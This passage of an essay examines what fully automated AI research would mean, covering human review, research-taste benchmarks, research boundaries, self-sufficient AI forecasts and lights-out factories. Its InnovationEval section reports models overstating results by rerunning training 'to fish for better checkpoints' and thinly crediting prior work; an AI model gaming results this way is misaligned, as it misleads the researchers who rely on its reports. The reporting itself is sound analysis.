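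Woodruff thinks this would often make review look faster without making it better. A company can shorten approval times by giving reviewers smaller changes and better tests, or by having one model approve another's work, and its statistics will look the same either way. If nobody understands a change, the company may not discover a fault in it for months. The risk is greatest for rare, expensive faults, which a company also can't rule out by looking at its record.

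For cheap work that later trials will test anyway, the case for replacing the human checker is already strong. But in flagship runs, a mistake is so expensive that even a small chance of catching one can justify several people's time. This depends on people remaining good at checking. The reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data mostly knew the code already, and engineers who no longer write code will gradually lose that knowledge. As c falls towards zero, the check stops being worth its cost, so a company could rationally stop using human reviewers even if its AI makes as many mistakes as before.

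## Doing the research and choosing what to research

A company that no longer checks its AI's work may still tell the AI what to work on. Whether its research then counts as fully automated depends on how specific its instructions are. People might choose every experiment, or only say what the next model is for.

### From the next step to the final aim

Research involves choices at several levels. A project on mathematical ability shows five of them:

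- Next step: a test run gives an odd result, and a researcher decides whether to repeat it or look for a bug.
- Experiment: the researcher picks which mixtures of training text to compare, and in what size of model.
- Project: the team sets out to learn how training text affects mathematical ability.
- Research agenda: the company puts most of its compute into reasoning this year and drops its work on speech.
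- Final aim: somebody decides what the better model is for, such as profit, medicine or safety.

Careers at Anthropic follow a similar path. New employees fix faults that someone else has described, more experienced ones are given a goal and work out their own approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

A test can measure skill at making most of these choices, because each can be judged by how well it serves the goal at the level above. If the project is to improve mathematical ability, a good experiment helps to do that without wasting compute. The final aim has no higher goal to be judged against, and it expresses what somebody wants. An agenda combines the two, since it depends partly on a forecast of which research will succeed and partly on a view of which results would be worth having.

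Research taste covers most research choices other than the final aim. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems could acquire these abilities at different times, so a claim that AI has or lacks research taste is unclear unless it specifies which ability.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude makes the smallest research choices, using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos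 Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could move either figure by about eight percentage points.

The researcher had gone wrong at every one of these moments, so an ordinary suggestion could win. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose every decision belongs to one of these two groups, and a share q of them are detours. A company that always followed the model would then get the better step in

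0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of cases. That is more than half only if researchers go astray in over 68% of their decisions, which seems unlikely at a leading company. Claude would be more useful for second opinions, but then somebody has to recognise when the second opinion is better. People also still step in often during longer work. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

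### Designing experiments and ranking them

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can choose a good series of experiments when the problem is fixed. The model has 40 hours of chip time to get the best score it can on one of eight tasks, such as selecting training data. It describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs the experiment on a single chip and reports the result. Everyone uses the same coding agent, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI advice, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

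Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score with half the chip time, so better taste has the same effect as faster chips. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they now reach a good result much sooner. Their final scores relative to the experts' have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

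This is parity or better on one skill, since it compares AI without people to people without AI. It doesn't test whether an expert could still improve the model's choices. Judging by the transcripts, an expert might do so by checking whether gains are due to chance. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain held up.

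The tasks also came with a clear score, which much frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who also worked without it.

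None of 540 submissions by models contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, or good scores on these tasks may not require invention.

Agents do less well when they have to choose among their own ideas. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. Other agents then tried to run all 415 proposals, and AI judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than whichever experiment the agent had written down first. A company with plenty of compute could run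 all five experiments, but one with only enough compute for a single experiment would gain little from the ranking.

This kind of judgement may be trainable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models to predict which of two competing ideas scored better, using pairs from public leaderboards where the scores were already known. This approach would be harder to use for research agendas, because a company pursues few of them and never learns how the ones it rejected would have turned out.

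### Projects with a goal and a score

The best evidence that agents can run a whole project comes from an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

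PGR = (P − W) / (S − W).

P is the strong model's performance after training on the weak model's judgements, W is the weak model's own performance, and S is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if W were 60% and S were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that P was 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that P was 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings with each other. Some succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

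The contest favored the agents, which could invent new methods and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, while the people were adjusting published methods. People also chose the problem, built the scoring and helped direct the research by assigning each of the nine agents a different starting approach. When Wen and colleagues left out these assignments, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

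The results only partly carried over to other settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another method worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model at Anthropic, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they applied it badly. Even if they did, a PGR of 0.97 on one dataset falls well short of solving weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise. Designing these evaluations is technical work, but it also involves choosing what the agents will pursue.

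InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, was more demanding. Owen and Bye report that it gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a post-training method, then compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

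Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until they got a lucky result. Fable 5 wrote in its records that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models also gave little detail about the earlier methods they had built on.

People set the goal and the score in both experiments, yet agents did far better than people in one and far worse in the other. The most likely explanation is that the agents were held to different standards. The first experiment compared them with a week of people tuning old methods, while the second compared them with a successful new method that other researchers had thought worth publishing. A lack of ideas only partly explains the agents' results on InnovationEval, since two newer models had probably seen the human method in training and still failed to match its results.

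### Questions without a score

Much research starts from a question, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do this, using two papers that had not yet been published. The agent received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agent wrote as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

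The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were also good and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A researcher on the personas paper observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

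AI reviewers also warned the agents about many of the same faults that the human authors criticised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result, although that model spent its whole budget in just over two days.

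Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they were already sceptical of runaway self-improvement. These biases can't explain much of the result, since the AI reviewers rejected the papers too. A better reason for caution is that both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the study shows why success at projects with a fixed score may not carry over to research without one. An agent optimising a score can see when an approach has stopped working, but these agents had to judge whether a negative result meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak.

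### Choosing the agenda

One way to test AI on larger choices is to compare its proposals with the new directions that research communities choose each year. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. The agents' ideas matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The agents often found the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches.

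An agent that fails to predict what people will publish may still have good taste, since it could be proposing better work that nobody has thought of. Zhong and colleagues checked this by having experts review proposals without knowing which ones AI had written. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This is fairly good evidence that the agents were missing the better directions, but many of the models tested were small and cheap, so the 18% probably understates what the best models can do.

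Inside the companies, people still set the research agenda. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence of any of four frontier companies relying on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Planning also makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, but this is only weak evidence because planning takes few words. A research director's decisions might also fill one page among the thousands that a department writes in a year. The METR assessment doesn't show how well AI would choose what to research if a company let it.

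### Whether choosing the goal is part of research

Under some definitions of full automation, people would still choose the final aim. When OpenAI announced its research targets in October 2025, Pachocki described the system it wanted as one "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan*. A system could do that while people chose its projects. A stricter definition would require AI to choose the projects too, with people deciding only what purpose the projects serve. On this view, the research is fully automated even though people set its aim, just as a charity that offers a prize for a malaria vaccine chooses an aim without doing the research.

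The opposing view is that choosing what is worth doing is the core of research, and the rest is labour. Anthropic takes this objection seriously but replies that AI rarely advances through great insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never developed good judgement about what to research, Anthropic expects progress to keep accelerating, because each person could direct far more work.

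That reply shows that progress can speed up while people choose the direction, but not that the company could do without their choices, however little time these take. If a person spends one afternoon choosing a research agenda that makes every chip twice as productive as the agenda AI would have picked, losing that person halves progress. Anthropic reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue, which makes choosing well more valuable.

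Another objection to full automation is about who should choose what to research. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that doing so would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect "deciding what is worth doing" to be a key long-term role for people. They think that by March 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers may do a significant fraction of the company's research. The Decoder contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier goal of full automation and calls the new tone much more cautious.

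Altman and Pachocki describe a role they want people to have. Evidence that AI chooses projects better than any person would not refute them, just as a computer's ability to predict elections would not be a reason to stop voting. But their position can't settle whether AI can do all of the research, which is what most forecasts are about.

### A laboratory with one sentence a year

In a hypothetical laboratory, the only human writes one sentence a year, such as "Build a model that helps doctors recognise rare diseases earlier," and AI systems do everything else, including choosing the projects. Under the definition that lets people set the final aim, this laboratory is fully automated. Someone who thinks that choosing what is worth doing is the core of research would say that a human still does its most important work.

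Now suppose the sentence is "Build a language model that relies on attention alone", which is roughly the idea behind the Transformer. It takes no longer to write, but it could save the AI years of searching because the person has contributed an answer. We can't distinguish these two cases by counting the words or hours that people put in. A better test is to keep the aim fixed and ask whether the AI would take longer to reach it without the sentence. If the AI already knows that the aim is to help doctors, removing the first sentence wouldn't slow the AI down, but removing the second could delay the result by years.

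The removal tests also assume an aim, because measuring lost progress requires deciding what counts as progress. Suppose the laboratory's human leaves and the AI continues with last year's aim at full speed, but the person's aim has since changed, and 30% of the work goes into results that no longer matter to them. The loss is zero measured against the old aim and 30% measured against the new one. With Cotra's threshold of 25%, the laboratory passes by the first measure and fails by the second.

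An AI might become very good at predicting what a person will ask for next, but when its prediction differs from what the person says they want, the prediction is usually wrong. There are important exceptions, because people often ask for things without knowing what they will get. For example, someone who asks for a model with the highest score on a medical test might change the request after learning that the model would achieve it by ignoring unusual patients. An AI that explained this would help the person choose a better aim but leave the choice to them.

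Writing one sentence a year might count as "deciding what is worth doing", but the role Altman and Pachocki describe involves much more than that, including making trade-offs and applying judgement. The sentence about rare diseases leaves open whether to spend three more months reducing false alarms, or how much compute to divert from safety research. The AI would settle thousands of such questions, which together could matter more than the sentence. The person would decide even less if the AI drafted three possible sentences and asked the person to choose one, since it would already have ruled out everything else.

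These cases support a definition in which AI has to choose the agenda, projects and experiments at least as well as people could for a given aim. Tests so far suggest that AI is closest to this when designing experiments for a fixed problem, and further away when it has to decide what would count as an answer. If the definition also required AI to choose the final aim, improving its abilities would not be enough to meet it, because people would also have to give up that choice or lose it. A forecast of full automation would then have to include a forecast of whether that happens.

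## Where AI research begins and ends

A laboratory whose only human writes one sentence a year would still need chips, electricity and money, and people outside it would probably supply them. Whether its research is fully automated depends on whether their work counts as part of the research. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined a company where 30 AI copies had replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The interviewers described this company as fully automated, but the copies could only do what a person can do with a computer and the internet. Forethought notes that people might still have to maintain physical infrastructure and meet stakeholders. The company has automated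 all its research if research means work at a computer, but it may be far from doing so if research includes work on the machines themselves.

The work behind a better model ranges roughly from training code, at the core, to fundraising, at the periphery. People still work in all of these areas, but progress would stall faster if they left some than if they left others.

### Code and data

Agents already write most of the code in the innermost ring, but progress would slow without the people who set priorities, judge results and step in when the agents go wrong.

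A wider boundary around AI research would also include producing data, much of which now comes from paid experts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a program can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes an answer good. One of them, Katya (a pseudonym), had lost her work in content marketing to AI. She joined several hundred people who made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and nobody told her whose AI she was training.

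Katya worked for Mercor, which hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and advertises average pay of $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026). Lawyers can earn up to $400 an hour for this kind of work (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 2026). About 91% came from companies that build general-purpose models, and about two thirds of the total went to contractors. At $86 an hour, the contractors' share would pay for 4.8 million hours, or roughly 4,600 people working full time for those six months, and Mercor is one of several suppliers.

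*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody is chief executive of Mercor, which sells that knowledge, and high spending on it doesn't prove that progress would stall without it. AI can already do some of the work. Toner and colleagues report that companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, and that an employee at one frontier company was using AI tools to build about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments.

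Companies also buy such environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year. Simulated websites on which agents practise often cost about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. A company that lost its outside experts would still have everything it had bought, so it would run short gradually. Progress would probably continue in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and suffer most in fields like law. How much the shortage matters depends on whether AI that improves only at AI research counts as progress. Toner and colleagues think companies could fully automate AI research and still lack the data to make the resulting systems useful in other industries.

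### Testing and running the models

Because research depends on evaluations, CSET lists designing them among a research scientist's tasks. Safety testing is harder to place. Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon may not make the next model more capable, so a definition based on capabilities can leave this work out. Removing the safety testers might speed up progress, at least until an accident or a regulator stopped the company. A company could therefore pass a removal test for AI research while people still did all its safety testing.

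The models also need working computers. Software can do much of the maintenance, such as moving jobs away from faulty machines, but somebody has to replace the broken parts. Suppose 1% of a cluster's chips fail each month and the agents can work around them. Without repairs, 89% of the chips would still work after a year and 55% after five years, so research would slow down long before it stopped. But a failed cooling system could shut down the whole building in a day, and rerouting jobs would help only if the agents had somewhere else to send them.

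### Chips and money

If everyone who makes chips stopped, existing chips would keep working for years, but the supply of new ones would run out. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that are hard to write down.

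Cotra replies that chip supply already holds AI companies back, so they have good reason to train AI on what those workers know. She adds that more capable AI might also relearn it from textbooks and by trial and error, doing the work badly at first. Lee agrees that companies will try, but suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines. If so, the remaining tasks are rare and varied, which makes them the hardest to automate.

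The outermost ring contains fundraising, hiring, legal work and sales. A company with enough cash might go months without missing the people who do these jobs. But a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute would soon lose access to chips if investors and customers stopped paying. AI might take over part of this work too. One of Forethought's interviewees expected a company with abundant AI labour to assign some agents to earn money for more compute.

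### Three published boundaries

CSET's definition of AI research covers work on data and training methods, building tools for models to use, and designing and manufacturing better hardware. But when Toner and colleagues break the work into tasks, they concentrate on running experiments and training models. They list raising money, hiring, buying and managing hardware, and running offices as separate functions that the research depends on.

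These two descriptions don't fit together well. A worker who manufactures a better chip is doing AI research under the definition, but the task breakdown leaves out the technician who replaces that chip when it fails. CSET also gives operating data centres as an example of work that could prevent full automation if AI couldn't do it, so a company whose only remaining human workers are technicians could count as fully automated under one part of the report but not another. It is also unclear whether making more of last year's chips counts as AI research, although a larger cluster can improve the next model, as a better chip can.

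Epoch AI's task list follows the workflow of a frontier AI company, so it includes maintaining computing clusters but leaves out chip factories and investors. It also includes building datasets, but it's unclear whether people who do this work for a supplier are part of the workflow.

Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes AI research from AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and everything else that goes into producing and running AI systems. She applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to each sector separately. Production reaches adequacy, for example, when AI and robots could make at least some chips and power without people.

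Cotra expects AI to reach production supremacy after research supremacy. AI with research supremacy would probably need far less data to learn physical skills, and the remaining work would mainly be building enough robots and using AI in enough places. Cotra thinks that under production supremacy, human involvement would hinder any physical goal with a clearly observable outcome, from mining ore to sending something into space.

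A related milestone is self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and keep growing in number if every human died. This takes more than production adequacy. Suppose AI systems run on 10 million chips, 10% of the working chips fail each year, and the systems can make 500,000 new ones a year by themselves. They have reached production adequacy, but they lose a million chips in the first year and replace only half of them. The stock shrinks towards 5 million, where losses and production balance.

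Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They also disagree about a weaker version, in which AI directs people who do the remaining physical work. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are spread across the world. For example, even if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the rest.

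### What each feedback loop needs from people

The boundary also affects how fast AI could improve itself. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the loop that covers the whole supply chain, AI and robots also make more chips, which run more AI.

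The software loop needs people, or robots, only to keep existing machines powered, cooled and repaired, but it could still run into limits. In Forethought's interviews, researchers considered an imagined company with 900 times as much thinking to apply to research. They guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments take time and compute.

Improving chip technology also requires factories that can make new designs. Existing factories with human staff could make them, so AI could take over all the design work while people still handled the equipment.

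Expanding the whole supply chain takes physical work at every stage, including building factories, mining and constructing power plants, and robots must do this work if people don't. Denain and Rivière (2026) stress in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots are physical objects that someone has to build, whereas software can be copied. After a working prototype with all the abilities of a human worker, Lee would expect another 10 to 20 years before there were 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots.

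For someone worried about a sudden acceleration in AI progress, the narrow boundary around software is the most urgent to watch, because a software feedback loop could begin while people still made every chip. Automating everything within that boundary would be little evidence that AI could survive without people, since that depends on the whole supply chain.

### Experts who write tasks and users who supply data

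The expert contractors who write training tasks could count as researchers or as suppliers of an input, like an electricity company. They usually know about law or medicine rather than AI, and may not know which model they are helping to train. But an employee who wrote the same questions and grading criteria would be building a dataset, which both CSET and Epoch AI list as part of research. If contractors didn't count, a company could appear to automate its research by moving its researchers to a supplier's payroll. A test of what AI can do should therefore count this work regardless of who employs the person doing it.

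Users are more like research subjects than researchers. A company that studies how people use its chatbot wants to learn about those people, and an AI that imitated them could only guess at what they would do. Similarly, a drug company whose AI ran every clinical trial would still need patients. If users counted as researchers, no company that makes products for people could fully automate its research. A removal test should therefore leave the users in place, even though losing their data might slow progress a lot.

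In her second project for Mercor, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She assessed whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. The users were research subjects, while Katya was doing research work that an AI might learn to do.

The distinction can also apply within one person's work. A lawyer who checks whether a cited case supports an argument is doing work that AI could take over. When the same lawyer reports which of two drafts is more pleasant to read, the lawyer is a research subject, because the company is learning about the lawyer's own preferences.

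### One company under three boundaries

In this example, a company makes 100 units of progress in two years. AI chooses its projects, writes its code and runs its experiments. Outside experts write some of its training tasks, people at other firms design and make its chips, and technicians and power-plant workers keep everything running. Each row of the table removes more of these people and applies Cotra's 25% threshold. The company keeps its investors, sales staff and users in every row.

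| Boundary | People removed | Progress left | Removal loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own research workflow, based on Epoch AI's list | The company's researchers and engineers | 90 | 10% | Fully automated |
| Research, data and better hardware, as in CSET's definition | Also the outside experts and the people who design and make better chips | 40 | 60% | Not fully automated |
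| Cotra's research and production together | Also everyone else who makes, powers or repairs the machines | 1 | 99% | Far from automated |

The numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that the power fails after about a week. Cotra's own scheme would rate the company's research and production separately. The AI is equally capable in all three rows, so anyone who claims that AI research is fully automated should say where they draw the boundary of AI research. This company could truthfully say that AI can do nearly all the work of its own research staff, as long as it added that outside experts still write training tasks and that people still make, power and repair the chips.

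## Factories that run without people on the floor

Manufacturers have claimed to run factories without people since at least 1980, and what they mean also depends on which people they count. A lights-out factory, or dark factory, can make its product with nobody on the production floor, so it could in principle switch off the lights. Few factories work this way all the time. *Working Without Workers*, an article about American plants, describes metal-stamping machines in Rhode Island that run without people for one shift a day. At another company it describes, workers come in to collect the finished parts and prepare them for delivery. Michigan Public (2011) reported on a mould maker that still employed 30 people, although one operator programmed several machines, which then carved steel largely unattended.

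### FANUC's robot plants

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine tool controls, has one of the longest records of unattended production. According to its *Integrated Report 2025*, the company began machining parts at night without people in 1980. In 2002 it introduced robot cells, in which robots load and unload groups of machine tools. These cells could run unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. *Introduction to FANUC CELL 60 and its application* (Lee, Ono and Lee, 1993) described runs of 72 hours.

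Machine Design's *Barely There* repeats a popular estimate that FANUC's robots build 50 robots a day and can run untended for 30 days. The output figure is out of date, since the International Federation of Robotics put production in 2021 at about 8,000 robots a month, or more than 260 a day. The 30 days matches FANUC's claim for its machining cells, which make parts, so it doesn't show that a whole factory could run alone for a month. FANUC's current company profile (2026) describes unmanned machining for long hours, including nights and weekends. Workers still assemble heavy units, helped by robots designed to work safely beside people.

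FANUC's factories have very few people in them. Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, describes one where four workers per shift supervise robots building robots. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes touring a site with 20 factories and more than 2,700 robots, where a crowd of visitors turned to stare at a single worker who seemed to be cleaning or lubricating the machines. But the company as a whole had 10,113 employees in March 2025, up from 6,327 nine years earlier, and they include the people who design, sell and repair its robots.

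### Philips and Xiaomi

Markoff (2012), in *Skilled work, without the worker*, compared two Philips factories that made electric shavers. The one in China used hundreds of workers with hand tools. The one in Drachten, in the Netherlands, used 128 robot arms for the same work, and they moved so fast that Philips put them in glass cages to protect the people supervising them. Tilley counts nine production workers at Drachten, who mostly checked quality at the end of the line, so the factory still had a few people on the floor.

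Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* reports that the Drachten site had 1,500 employees and produced close to eight million shavers a year. Philips also develops its new shavers there. The count of nine production workers comes from a different year and may cover only the most automated line, but even 90 would have been only 6% of the staff.

Reports differ on how much of Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing is automated. New Atlas quotes Lei Jun, the company's founder, as saying that "100% of the key processes are automated". SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation of the whole line at 81%, with a few people supervising and maintaining it. Both figures can be true, because Xiaomi decides which processes are key. By October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026), Xiaomi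 claimed to operate around the clock without "human production workers on the shop floor", which doesn't rule out technicians.

The output figures don't agree either. A capacity of 10 million phones a year is about one every three seconds. Xiaomi advertises one per second, which would be over 31 million a year, but SlashGear calls that rate an exaggeration. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) gives a rate in its title that would be about five million a year. None of these accounts reports how long the line has run without anyone touching it.

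### Newer dark factories in China

Chinese companies and news media now use the term for many kinds of site. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a machine-tool maker in Shenyang that has converted three workshops. At ten at night the reporters saw hardly anyone, while more than ten large machines worked on parts that driverless carts had delivered. A manager told them that one person used to run at most two machines and that efficiency had risen by 50%. If that means output per worker, the labour needed for each part has fallen by only a third. An AI system in the factory watches for people smoking, so people evidently still go in.

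The same report describes an ore-processing plant where robots inspect and clean the machinery and staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away, so the plant still has operators even if nobody is on the floor. Xinhua's *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) describes a Geely plant that runs day and night and can make up to 300,000 cars a year, but does not give the number of workers. Gizchina's *Xiaomi’s Wuhan "Dark Factory"* (2026) applies the label to a warehouse that handles 90,000 sets of goods a day but does not manufacture anything.

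### The work that remains

The people who remain at these sites do six main kinds of work.

| Work | How often | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Every shift or every few days | Carts and automatic warehouses feed FANUC's cells | Restock materials and, at simpler plants, collect finished parts |
| Quality decisions | Constantly | Robots measure parts | Judge what is hard to measure, such as a part's appearance |
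| Maintenance | On a schedule | Robots inspect and clean the ore plant | Lubricate machines and replace worn parts |
| Changeover | When the product changes | Feeders at Drachten learn to handle new parts | Teach the machines and check the first results |
| Unforeseen faults | Rarely and irregularly | Cells repeat a step that failed | Find the cause and repair it |
| Design of the line | Every few years | Simulate and test designs | Decide how to make the product |

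Machines keep taking over parts of this work. At its Tsukuba plant, which opened in 2018, FANUC found that preventing minor stoppages was the key to long unattended runs. When a camera there fails to find a part, the cell tries again without stopping the line, according to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*. Visual inspection and screw inspection were still hard to automate. In 2024 the company opened a plant that also automates some setup work, such as changing the jaws that hold a part in a lathe, according to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. A robot supplier told Assembly Magazine that changing products at Drachten took a few minutes of teaching and no new hardware, though a supplier has good reason to make this sound easy.

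Of the tasks still left to people, repairing unforeseen faults is the one that is rare but indispensable. A line could keep making the same shaver for years without designers, but it would stop at the first serious fault the machines couldn't clear themselves if nobody was there to repair it.

### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, hoping that automation would help it catch up with Japanese carmakers. It set up a robot company with FANUC in 1982. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots, some of which painted each other instead of the cars. GM had to send cars to an older plant for repainting, and later took out some of the robots and gave their work back to people. Over the same period, GM's joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, built better cars with less labour and far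 less new automation.

GM therefore had access to much the same technology as FANUC. The results probably differed partly because FANUC makes standardised products and designs them for automated production. Its designers also talk to the factory staff every day. A car has many more parts, some of them flexible, and GM was introducing new models and new machines at the same time.

Tesla later bought the Fremont factory and made a similar mistake there with the Model 3. By the spring of 2018 it was making far fewer than the 5,000 cars a week it had planned. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that didn't work, and in April its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that excessive automation was a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla also added an assembly line, in a tent outside the factory, that relied much more on people. It made 5,000 cars in the last week of June.

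One of Tesla's robots was supposed to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, but it kept failing to pick them up, which people could do easily. Then Tesla tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and stopped fitting them. This removed the need for a better robot or a worker, but somebody had to ask whether the task was worth doing.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

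GM and Tesla could go back to manual work because they still had people who knew how to do it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that knowledge may not last. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where a computer controls normal operation and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

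Designers often automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job and can make the hard parts harder. An operator who no longer controls the plant loses the fine skills needed to do so and forgets knowledge they rarely use. The operator also has no up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Before automation, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency at an automated plant, operators have to act without that preparation, when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

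Watching the system is no easier. After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. The computer may also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. If the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operators can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

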